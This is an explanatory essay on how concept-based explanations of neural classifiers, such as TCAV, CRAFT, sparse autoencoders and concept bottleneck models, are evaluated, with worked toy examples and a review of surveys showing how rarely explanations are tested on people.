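# How concept-based explanations of AI models are evaluated, and why the evidence is thin

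## What a concept-based explanation is and what it can be judged on

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by listing properties that a person can name, such as stripes, wing colour or gender, and giving the weight of each. Researchers first developed most of these methods for neural networks that classify images, and have since applied them to text. The methods are an alternative to an older approach, input attribution, which scores every pixel of an image or every word of a text by its contribution to the output. For images, the result is a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

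An explanation of either kind is a claim about a model, and it can be false, or true but useless to the reader. Telling these cases apart requires a test, and what the test must check depends on how the explanation was produced.

### One wrong prediction, explained twice

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon. A ResNet50, a standard image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, labelled it "shovel". A heatmap for this prediction marks the pixels that mattered most, but the reader has to guess what the network detected there.

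The concept explanation for the same prediction lists "dirt" and "ski pants" as the strongest influences and shows where each appears in the image. Pictures of shovels often contain dirt, and people who clear snow from a driveway tend to wear ski pants. The training data probably contained no astronaut's trousers, so the network seems to have matched them to the most similar thing it had learned. With weights added (these are invented), the whole explanation would fit on one line: dirt 0.5, ski pants 0.3, everything else 0.2. A reader could then guess that the network will also predict "shovel" for other pictures of people in padded trousers on bare ground, a guess that a single heatmap hardly supports.

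### Concept directions and the TCAV score

To produce such a list, a method has to look inside the model. A neural network computes in layers, so an analyst can split it at any layer into two functions. The first, the encoder h, turns an input x into that layer's activations, which are p numbers. The second, g, turns those numbers into the output, so the full model is f(x) = g(h(x)).

People can rarely interpret a single activation, so most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the p-dimensional space of activations, meaning a weighted combination of many activations. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual name for this direction, concept activation vector (CAV), and a method for finding it. To find the CAV for "striped", the analyst runs photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs through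 h, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The CAV, written v, is the vector of length one that is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points to the striped side. Thirty pictures per concept from a search engine were enough in one of the paper's cases.

The next step measures whether the model responds to that direction. For an image x and a class k, the sensitivity is the directional derivative

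S(x) = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v,

which tells how fast the model's score for class k rises when the activations move a little way along v. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the images of class k for which S(x) is greater than zero.

A toy case with two activations shows the arithmetic. Let the CAV for "striped" be v = (0.6, 0.8), and take five photographs of zebras:

| Photograph | Gradient of the "zebra" score | S(x) | Does the score rise? |
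|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | yes |
| 4 | (0.5, −1) | −0.5 | no |
| 5 | (3, 0) | 1.8 | yes |

The zebra score rises for four of the five photographs, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is a tenth as large, and the TCAV score would still be 0.8 if all five sensitivities were a hundred times smaller. A TCAV score of 0.8 means that a nudge towards stripes raises the zebra score for 80 per cent of the zebra photographs, not that stripes make up 80 per cent of the decision. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the magnitudes into account.

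A linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of images, so even a set of random images yields a CAV. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues train the CAV repeatedly, typically 500 times, each time against a new batch of random images, and keep the concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one network, the test rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high for zebras at one layer. The concepts that passed included "red" for fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons. Kim and colleagues also tried the method on captioned images for which they knew roughly what the network relied on.

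Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, point out that a significant TCAV score establishes only that a concept is related to the output. An analyst could test a dozen concepts, find that all of them are weakly related to the output, and never test the one that determines it.

### Where the concepts come from

That last problem is built into TCAV, because the user has to supply the concepts. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method designed to find concepts nobody had thought to ask about. ACE takes images of one class (50 were enough for an ImageNet class) and cuts each into segments at three levels of detail, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It resizes the segments, runs them through the network, and clusters those with similar activations. It then drops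 the outliers, treats each cluster as a concept, and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. For the class "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked first, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

Clustering is limited because it must assign every segment to exactly one concept. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) replaced it with matrix factorisation in a method known as ICE. ICE puts the activations of n image regions into a table A with n rows, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it, A ≈ UVᵀ. The k columns of V are the concept directions, and each row of U gives how much of every concept one region contains. One can feed the product to g in place of the original activations and see how far the output moves.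 ACE has no way to turn its explanation back into a prediction.

CRAFT, the method behind the astronaut example, averages the activations of random image crops over position, then factorises them. ICE works position by position, and Fel and colleagues object that it may therefore treat grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as two concepts.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that these methods all solve the same problem, known as dictionary learning. Each minimises the squared difference between A and UVᵀ, and the methods differ in the restriction they place on the tables U and V.

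- K-means clustering, as in ACE, lets each row of U name a single concept. The activation of a dog on a lawn has to go under "dog" or under "grass".
- Principal component analysis (PCA) demands that the concept directions stand at right angles to one another. It reconstructs A best, and it allows negative amounts of a concept, which are hard to make sense of.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), as in ICE and CRAFT, forbids negative entries. The same activation may come out as 0.7 of "dog" plus 0.4 of "grass", and concepts can only add up.
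- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets a neural network compute U from A and allows at most K entries in each row to differ from zero.

Recent work on the inner workings of language models has concentrated on sparse autoencoders, according to *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). None of the four methods needs labelled concepts, so nothing guarantees that people will recognise the directions they find. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes the concepts found by unsupervised probing in general as important to the model but not necessarily interpretable to people.

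In concept bottleneck models (CBMs), by contrast, the concepts are part of the model from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict a set of labelled concepts first and to compute the output from those predictions alone. One network estimated ten clinical variables from knee x-rays, including bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and used them to predict the severity of arthritis. Another predicted 112 attributes of a bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used them to choose one of 200 species. A radiologist who disagrees about a bone spur can overwrite that value and see how the grade changes. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the concepts ought to explain the prediction well because everything that passes from input to output passes through them. This holds only to the extent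 that the value the network labels "bone spur" represents actual bone spurs. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that changing a value inside the model provides information only about the model, not about the patient's knee.

### Three parts, each of which can fail

TCAV, ACE, ICE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders are post-hoc methods, meaning they explain a model that has already been trained. Such methods are often described as having two steps. For instance, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes finding the internal encoding of the concepts and then determining their effect on the output. Poché and colleagues list three components: the concept space, the importance of each concept, and the interpretation of the concepts, which is how a person gets to see or name them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*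 (2026) also separates interpretation from importance. Interpretation should be treated as its own component because it can be wrong even when the other two are right.

The directions in the concept space may leave out something the model relied on, or blend several things into one. Fel and colleagues observed that a classifier's late layers merge concepts that earlier layers keep separate, so the choice of layer partly determines which concepts a method can find. When concepts are merged, CRAFT goes back to an earlier layer and splits the merged concept into parts.

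The importance of a concept can mean different things depending on how it is measured. CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records how the output varies. A concept's index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts stay fixed. Suppose a class score equals three times the amount of concept A plus the amount of concept B, the two concept directions are at right angles, and every image contains one unit of each. The Sobol indices are then 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Both TCAV scores are 1.0, because more of either concept raises the output on every image. Both results are correct, but a reader who sees them labelled only "importance" would conclude from the first that A matters far more than B and from the second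 that they matter equally. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) instead measures which concepts made the model prefer one particular class to another.

Someone then has to interpret each direction. In the astronaut example, the method returned directions and the image crops that activate them most, and people labeled one direction "ski pants" after looking at its crops. If that direction actually responds to any thick, creased fabric, the explanation misleads readers even though the concept space and the weight may both be sound. Fel and colleagues are more careful elsewhere, writing that the concepts for the class "chain saw" "seem to be" the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. For text, Poché and colleagues show the five words that activate a concept most strongly. Another common practice is to have a language model write a label from the strongest examples,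 which adds another possible source of error.

The designer of a concept bottleneck model names the concepts before training, so the remaining doubt is whether the trained network uses each concept in the sense of its name.

### Faithfulness, plausibility, readability, simulatability

Four words recur in the literature on judging explanations, and authors do not always keep them apart.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses the difference and gives the example of a text generator that is trained on explanations written by people and then used to comment on another model's decisions. Its comments will sound right because it learned to imitate those explanations, but nothing ties them to the decisions. The same paper says that a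 plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Readability is how easily a person can tell what a concept stands for. It is a property of a single concept, whereas plausibility is a property of the whole explanation. For example, "grey fur" is a readable concept whether or not anyone believes that it drove the output. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) approximates readability automatically by measuring the coherence of the patterns that most activate a concept. It acknowledges that coherence leaves out other aspects of readability, such as whether the patterns mean anything. Ghorbani and colleagues had earlier listed meaningfulness, coherency and importance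 as three separate requirements.

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen explanations of a model can predict its outputs on new inputs. Poché and colleagues, who used language models in place of people, describe a test with three phases. The participant first learns what the task is, then studies examples with the model's outputs and explanations, and finally predicts the outputs for new examples. The final phase includes no explanations because they would give the answers away. The score is the share of correct predictions, which is hard to interpret without the score of participants who saw the same examples without explanations.

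A hypothetical classifier shows how an explanation can have some of these properties but not others. It sorts photographs into wolves and huskies, and its designers do not know that it has learned to label a photograph "wolf" whenever there is snow on the ground.

Explanation A reads "direction 217: 0.9, direction 40: 0.1". It is faithful, because direction 217 represents snow and the model stops answering "wolf" when an analyst removes it. But the crops that illustrate direction 217 show a snowdrift, a white wall, an overexposed sky and a sheep, and nobody who looks at them can tell which shared feature matters here.

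Explanation B reads "pointed muzzle: 0.6, grey fur: 0.4". Both concepts are easy to picture, and a zoologist might mention them. But the model uses neither, so removing them doesn't change its output.

Simulatability tests can expose the flaws in both explanations, since A gives a participant nothing to work with and B gives the wrong rule, but the result depends on the test photographs. Suppose there are 100 wolves, 90 of them on snow, and 100 huskies, 90 of them on grass. A participant who believes B and always recognises the animals will predict the model's output correctly for 180 of the 200 photographs, or 90 per cent, even though B is wrong about how the model works. The error shows only in the 20 unusual photographs. A high simulatability score is therefore no proof of faithfulness unless the test includes enough cases in which the rival explanations predict different outputs.

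Zhang and colleagues found something close to explanation A in practice, when the most faithful of three methods produced the least readable concepts. They measured a form of faithfulness they call fidelity, which is how often the model keeps its label when activations rebuilt from the concepts replace the original ones. PCA did best, with NMF close behind and clustering last. They then showed people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to match it to one of five candidate concepts, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, participants correctly matched 74.4 per cent of the NMF concepts, 66.3 per cent of the clusters and 37.8 per cent of the PCA concepts.

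The groups were small, with 157 participants spread over nine conditions, but PCA came last in all three models tested. On this ResNet50, the PCA group reported about the same confidence as the NMF group (78.3 against 77.7 per cent), even though the PCA group mostly picked the wrong concept and the NMF group mostly picked the right one. With a classifier of bird species, the PCA group was less confident than the NMF group (61.1 against 79.5 per cent). Confidence is therefore an unreliable guide to whether people have understood a concept. The fidelity score, which Zhang and colleagues computed without showing a concept to anyone, did not reveal this misunderstanding.

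## What counts of papers and surveys of practitioners show

Zhang and colleagues computed a faithfulness score and also ran an experiment with people. Several groups have counted how often researchers do either. They found experiments with people in anywhere from under 1 per cent to about a third of papers, and much of the difference comes from which papers they looked at and how they searched.

### What 617 conference papers claimed

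Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that explainability research should settle its definitions and tests before it produces more methods. To support this argument, they surveyed papers from three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They selected papers whose abstracts contain words such as "explainable" or "interpretability", then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide which were mainly about explaining models. Gemini then answered the same 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the remaining 617 papers. The paper gives the period as 2023 to 2024, though its results table covers the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR.

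As a check, they put the questions to papers from two neighbouring conferences of 2025, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing). The main results, in per cent of papers:

| What the paper claims | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a new method | 77 | 77 | 66 |
| Tests faithfulness | 56 | 62 | 55 |
| Proposes a new evaluation metric | 17 | 12 | 20 |
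| Runs a user study | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Simulates a user study | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Defines explainability formally | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Is mainly about concepts, including sparse autoencoders | 31 | 42 | 25 |
| Is mainly about input attribution | 18 | 23 | 9 |

Some caution is needed with the last two columns. Nearly all the CVPR shares are multiples of 1/26, which suggests they are based on 26 papers. The 19 per cent with a user study would then be five papers.

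To check the language model's reading, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 of its answers at random, worked out the answers themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88 per cent). With so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 96 per cent. There were 20 questions, so the check covers each about once. An error rate of 12 per cent matters little for a figure like 77 per cent but could badly distort one like 11 per cent. The question about user studies may be one of the easier ones, though, because papers that recruit participants usually mention it plainly.

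The answers also record only what papers claim, so a paper counts towards the 56 per cent if it claims to test faithfulness, however weak the test. The survey leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

Concept papers outnumbered attribution papers at all six conference editions in the main survey, narrowly at ICML 2024 (26 against 25 per cent) and by almost three to one at NeurIPS 2024. A shortage of papers therefore isn't holding back the evaluation of concept-based explanations.

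The survey doesn't show whether researchers test concept explanations less than heatmaps, because the appendix breaks the answers down by conference and not by type of explanation. Since 31 and 56 add up to less than 100, anywhere from none to all of the concept papers could have tested faithfulness.

Even if every paper with a user study had been about concepts, those papers would make up only about a third of the concept papers. So, if the language model read the papers correctly, at least two thirds of the concept papers had no user study. By the same reasoning, at least about 40 per cent of the attribution papers had none, but these minimums don't show which kind of paper lacked user studies more often.

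### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to people who had worked with explanations. Of the 43 who answered, nine had used only models simple enough to read directly. The main results cover the other 34, most of whom (71 per cent) worked at universities. They described a recent project and could tick several answers to each question.

Their choice of methods was almost the reverse of what the conference papers suggest. Attribution was the most common, used by 24 people (70.6 per cent), while only ten (29.4 per cent) had used concept-based explanations. The 24 attribution users named 16 techniques between them. People mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9 per cent) or because it was popular (47.1 per cent). Rigorous research behind the method mattered to 29.4 per cent.

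Of the respondents, 44.1 per cent said they had checked that their explanations were correct by comparing them with expert knowledge, 38.2 per cent by running sanity checks suited to their problem, 35.3 per cent by using a quantitative metric and 11.8 per cent (four people) by running a user study. Another 23.5 per cent had not checked at all, and most of these assumed that the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

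The most popular of these checks, expert judgment, is weak because it tests only whether an explanation is plausible. A zoologist who approves of "pointed muzzle" and "grey fur" has no way of knowing that the model relied on the snow in the image.

Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44.1 per cent) ticked "I did not know how to check the explanation quality" as a problem they had met. The lack of tests for concept explanations can't be the only reason. Twenty-four of the 34 used attribution, for which many tests exist, so at least five of the fifteen must have used it. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for real work. They may be right, but the questionnaire did not ask people why they didn't use the metrics, and some may never have heard of them.

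Even so, 44.1 per cent said that the explanations had helped significantly and 32.4 per cent that they had helped moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. I expect this selection bias to have less effect on the answers about checking, but with 34 respondents, each answer changes a result by about three percentage points.

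### The tests that attribution methods already have

A heatmap ranks the pixels of an image by importance, and the oldest family of tests uses that ranking. In a deletion test, the analyst blanks out the most important pixels first and records the model's output after each step. If the heatmap is right, the output should drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a curve that rises early is good.

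Both tests feed the model pictures with holes or blurs, unlike those it was trained on. The output may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, not because the missing pixels mattered. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019, usually called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The analyst removes the top-ranked pixels from all the training and test images, trains a new model on the altered training images, and measures how much accuracy drops. The new model has been trained on images with holes, but it is not the model the heatmap was meant to explain. Retraining for every method and every share of removed pixels also takes a lot of computation.

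The randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, without removing any pixels, and draws the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks the same as before, it cannot depend on what the model had learned. A variant trains the model on shuffled labels instead. Some widely used gradient-based methods failed, and *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the reasons why researchers turned to concepts. Passing the test proves little, because a method that returned new random noise each time would also pass.

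Researchers can also share software and data for these tests:

- Quantus is a Python library with more than thirty published metrics, grouped under headings such as faithfulness, robustness, complexity and randomisation.
- OpenXAI combines datasets, trained models and metrics with public leaderboards. It includes a generator of artificial data for which the important features are known in advance.
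- ERASER covers text. It has seven datasets in which people marked the words that justify the right answer, and it scores an explanation both on its overlap with those words and on its faithfulness to the model.

ERASER defines two faithfulness scores. Let p(x) be the probability the model gives to its answer for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out. Comprehensiveness is p(x) − p(x without r), which should be large. Sufficiency is p(x) − p(r alone), which should be close to zero. These scores correspond to deletion and insertion, respectively, and an explanation can score perfectly on one and fail the other.

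The snow-detecting classifier from the previous section shows how, with one change. Suppose that it gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 whenever it sees at least one patch of snow, and 0.1 otherwise. A photograph has snow on the left and on the right, and a heatmap ranks its four parts in this order:

| Rank | Part of the photograph | "Wolf" after deleting parts down to this rank | "Wolf" after inserting parts down to this rank |
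|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Snow on the left | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | The animal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | The sky | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Snow on the right | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| | Average | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The insertion score of 0.9 is the best any ranking could reach. The deletion score of 0.7 is the worst possible, since a ranking with both patches of snow at the top would get 0.3. Retraining would not help either, because a new model trained without the left patch could learn from the right one. Both scores are correct, but they measure faithfulness differently. Insertion measures whether the left patch is enough for the answer "wolf", which it is, and deletion measures whether the patch is necessary, which it isn't.

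Real disagreements are common, and they have more causes than this one. Moshkovitz and colleagues write that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and no single test captures them all, so a method may pass some and fail others. In 2026 they still recommend randomisation checks as a model of how to make a claim that an experiment could refute. They also still list the design of "gold standard" datasets as an open problem, and ask what the ImageNet of explainability research would be. So even after Quantus, OpenXAI and ERASER, the field lacks a benchmark whose results most researchers would accept. Attribution researchers do share a set of tests, though they argue about them, and two groups that disagree about a heatmap can at least run the same code on it.

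### How many papers test explanations on people

The lowest figure, 0.7 per cent, comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. With a librarian, they searched Scopus, a large database of publications, for English-language papers that mention explainable AI or a close equivalent in the title or abstract. After they excluded reviews and workshop papers, 18,254 remained. Of these, 253 also had a phrase like "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253. They set 16 aside as off topic, found an experiment with people in 128 and found none in the other 109. The 0.7 per cent is 128 divided by 18,254.

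This is better read as a minimum than as an estimate. Suh and colleagues scored only the 253 papers, so they did not count user studies that go unmentioned in the abstract. Their search also looks for "human" or "user" just before words such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", but not "study", so it would miss an abstract that mentions "a user study" and uses none of the other phrases.

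Suh and colleagues anticipate such worries, noting that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7 per cent. But they also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences. One in five of those papers evaluated explanations with users, and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. The two counts cover different literatures. Scopus covers every field, and presumably many of the 18,254 papers drawn from it apply an existing method to new data and don't claim to improve the method. For papers that propose methods, I think the 11 per cent found by Moshkovitz and colleagues or the 20 per cent found by Nauta and colleagues is a fairer guide.

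The flaws Suh and colleagues found in the 128 papers are at least as worrying as the percentage. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one. Such questions measure only plausibility, and that limitation matters in practice. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a review of 97 papers with user studies, found that explanations tended to make people feel they understood a model better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding objectively.

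Few of these counts separate out concept explanations. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), written in 2022, surveys experiments with people and sorts the explanations used in them into eleven categories, including feature importance and counterfactuals but not concepts. Experiments on concept explanations existed by then, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, but they evidently made up little of the research Ma reviewed.

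Poeta and colleagues come closest to counting user studies for concept methods alone. They reviewed work from 2017 to July 2023 that had appeared at top AI conferences or in leading journals, or that such papers cited. Two tables in their appendix mark whether each method came with a user study. By my tally, 14 of the 40 methods did (35 per cent), including half of the 16 post-hoc methods and a quarter of the 24 that build concepts into the model. The marks aren't entirely reliable, because the label-free concept bottleneck model is marked as having no user study although the main text mentions one.

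The 35 per cent figure is three times the rate that Moshkovitz and colleagues found for explainability papers in general. But Poeta and colleagues picked out prominent methods, which probably get more thorough evaluations, so the difference doesn't show that concept methods are better tested. The figure is still evidence that some concept explanations are tested on people.

A tick in a table also doesn't show what the participants did. Poeta and colleagues describe an experiment with CRAFT in which people had to predict the model's decisions on new images. This sounds very much like a simulatability test, yet Poché and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work that had applied simulatability to concept-based explanations.

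### Many measures under overlapping names

The measures are a clearer problem. Poeta and colleagues describe 24 of them in their appendix, and nine of the 40 methods came with a new one.

Ten of the 24 evaluation metrics listed, including the TCAV score and the Sobol index, measure how strongly a concept affects the prediction. These numbers are part of the explanation, so they can't be used to check it. For example, a high TCAV score for "striped" cannot confirm that the score is right.

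The names of the measures are also confusing. "Completeness" refers both to how well the concepts together predict the model's output and to how well a single concept covers a class of images. "Faithfulness" refers to how well the concepts predict the correct label. An explanation that is perfectly faithful in the sense used so far would reproduce the model's mistakes, so it could score badly on this measure if the model is often wrong.

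*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) offers its own classification of the automatic measures and similarly concludes that they overlap in meaning or computation, which makes it hard for practitioners to choose one. Poeta and colleagues add that experiments with people follow no standard protocol, so their results are hard to compare. By June 2025 there was enough criticism for a separate review, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*.

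Shared data is less of a problem, at least for images. Poeta and colleagues list 17 works that use CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird photographs with labels for visual attributes such as beak shape. But the labels don't record whether a particular classifier used the beak to recognise the bird, which is information a test of faithfulness would need.

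## Why a concept explanation is harder to score than a heatmap

Researchers give several reasons why concept explanations have no counterpart to Quantus or ERASER. Some apply equally to heatmaps, and others apply to only some concept methods.

### No shared unit

Any two attribution methods can return one score for each pixel of the same image, so an analyst can correlate the two maps or put both through the same deletion test. Concept methods return different kinds of objects. According to *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, the result may be a single boundary between two groups of activations (TCAV), a large set of directions (sparse autoencoders) or a component that the designers built into the model (concept bottleneck models).

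Two methods may also produce lists of concepts that don't match one to one. Suppose one method explains the "shovel" prediction by "dirt" and "ski pants", and another by "grey ground", "padding" and "boots". To compute how far they agree, someone must first decide whether "dirt" and "grey ground" are the same concept. Researchers also have to choose how many concepts to list. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that ICE used 10 concepts and that ACE and CRAFT used 25, and they call such choices arbitrary.

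The layer matters too. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) examined whether a CAV means the same thing at different layers. They proved that a nudge along one direction at an early layer can match a nudge along another direction at a later layer on every input only if the computation between the two layers is linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step along the early direction. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition.

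They scored how well a model's layers agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class score. The agreement score is 1 if all layers fall on the same side of the result for random directions, and 0 if they split evenly. For a ResNet-50 with 16 concepts and six classes, the average score was 0.868. Only 2.1 per cent of the scores were 0, but 14 per cent were 0.5 or lower, so in those cases at least a quarter of the layers fell on the opposite side from the rest. The choice of layer seldom reverses the result, but it does so often enough that a TCAV score from one layer is weak evidence about the whole model.

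Fel and colleagues address the lack of a shared unit by treating concept importance as ordinary attribution, with concepts in place of pixels. Once everyone uses the same set of concepts, an analyst can run the same deletion and insertion tests that are used on pixels. *FaCT* (2025) uses these tests to compare several importance measures on one shared concept set.

This works, but it tests only how well a method ranks concepts such as "dirt" and "ski pants", not whether these were the right concepts to look for. To compare methods that find different concepts, a test has to use something they have in common, such as the model's output.

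### Three ways to delete a concept

A deletion test for concepts also needs a way to delete a concept, and Kumar and Ahuja found a different procedure in almost every method they reviewed. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, while MCD fills the gap with invented surroundings. CRAFT leaves the image unchanged and sets the amount of the concept to zero inside the model. One test for CDISCO sets the model's weights to zero instead.

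Inside the model, an obvious procedure is to make the smallest change to the activations that leaves none of the concept. For a direction v of length one, *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* derives the result

h′ = h − (v · h) v,

which is known as projecting the direction out. A small invented model shows what can go wrong. Its score for "cow" before conversion to a probability, called the logit, is 3·h1 + h2. A photograph has the representation h = (2, 1), so its logit is 7. A concept method has found two directions, "grass" = (1, 0) and "meadow" = (0.8, 0.6), which overlap because the two things usually appear together.

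The photograph contains 2 units of "grass", and projecting them out leaves (0, 1) and lowers the logit from 7 to 1. It contains 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2 units of "meadow", and projecting those out instead leaves (0.24, −0.32) and lowers the logit to 0.4. The two drops, 6 and 6.6, add up to 12.6, which is more than the original logit. Deleting either concept also removes most of the other. Removing "grass" reduces "meadow" from 2.2 to 0.6, and removing "meadow" reduces "grass" from 2 to 0.24.

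If the numbers 2 and 1 were the brightness of two pixels, blanking them one at a time would lower the logit by 6 and 1, which add up to 7. Drops for pixels can fail to add up, as they did for the two patches of snow, but only when the model combines pixels non-linearly. This model is linear, so the double counting comes entirely from the overlap between the directions.

Other ways of deleting give other answers. CRAFT and Fel and colleagues describe the representation as a mixture, here 0.67 of "grass" plus 1.67 of "meadow", and set one of these amounts to zero. A third option is to replace the amount of a concept with its average over many photographs. Suppose that the average representation is (1.8, 1):

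| Way of deleting | Left without "grass" | Drop in logit | Left without "meadow" | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project the direction out | (0, 1) | 6 | (0.24, −0.32) | 6.6 |
| Set its amount in the mixture to zero | (1.33, 1) | 2 | (0.67, 0) | 5 |
| Replace its amount with the average | (1.8, 1) | 0.6 | (1.87, 0.90) | 0.48 |

"Meadow" matters slightly more than "grass" in the top row, far more in the middle row and slightly less in the bottom row. The drops in the middle row add up to 7. But setting the amount of "grass" to zero leaves 1.33 units in the "grass" direction, so it has not removed the concept. The amount of "grass" also depends on which other concepts are in the list, and would have been 2 if the method had never found "meadow".

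Setting a concept to zero measures everything it contributes, whereas setting it to its average measures only what this photograph adds by having more of it than usual. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives a reason to prefer the average. If every representation has a large, nearly constant amount of some direction, later computations may rely on it as a fixed offset. Setting it to zero then does a lot of damage, so the direction seems to carry important information even though it carries none.

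The average has the opposite weakness because it deletes only information that varies across the inputs, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every cow in the dataset stands on the same amount of grass, this test will show that grass doesn't matter, even if the model would never answer "cow" without it.

The ambiguity doesn't always change the result. Some concepts in *FaCT* were "always on", and the comparison of importance measures might have depended on whether the test could delete them. But the measure *FaCT* proposes outperformed the existing ones even when the test left those concepts in place.

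### Side effects and unfamiliar representations

Real networks have overlapping directions too. Nicolson and colleagues trained a model on artificial images in which only triangles were ever red, though some triangles were other colours. The "red" direction received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". But the model made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images containing a striped triangle, so it probably did not rely on redness. The "red" direction also partly represented "triangle". They also found that directions for colours that exclude each other tend to point away from one another, so "red" partly means "not blue" and "not green". Deleting the "red" direction would therefore also disturb how the model represents those colours.

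A separate line of research, concept erasure, tries to remove one concept (gender, for instance) from a model's representations and leave the rest intact. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines ideal erasure in a model that names concepts as changing the model's answer on every input it used to assign to the deleted concept, and on no other. The same paper found that some units respond to several concepts over the same range of values, both in the original model and in sparse autoencoders, so switching to a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee a clean deletion. *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2023) describes as an open question how much information full erasure must distort at a minimum.

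Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) explain in *MANCE* that the side effects of removing a concept are hard to prevent because researchers usually don't know which other concepts a representation contains, so they can't tell an algorithm to protect them. Their method changes a representation only along directions in which similar natural representations already differ. They report that, across 119 text and image settings, it removed more of the target concept than earlier methods did for the same damage to other concepts. But they measured that damage on labelled control concepts, so harm to unlabelled concepts could have gone unnoticed.

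Even a clean deletion could produce a representation that never occurs in normal use. In the cow example, projecting out "meadow" produced an activation of −0.32. Many networks replace negative activations with zero at each layer, so this value could never normally occur in them. The toy model still returns a sensible number because it is linear, but the later layers of a deep network might respond unpredictably to it.

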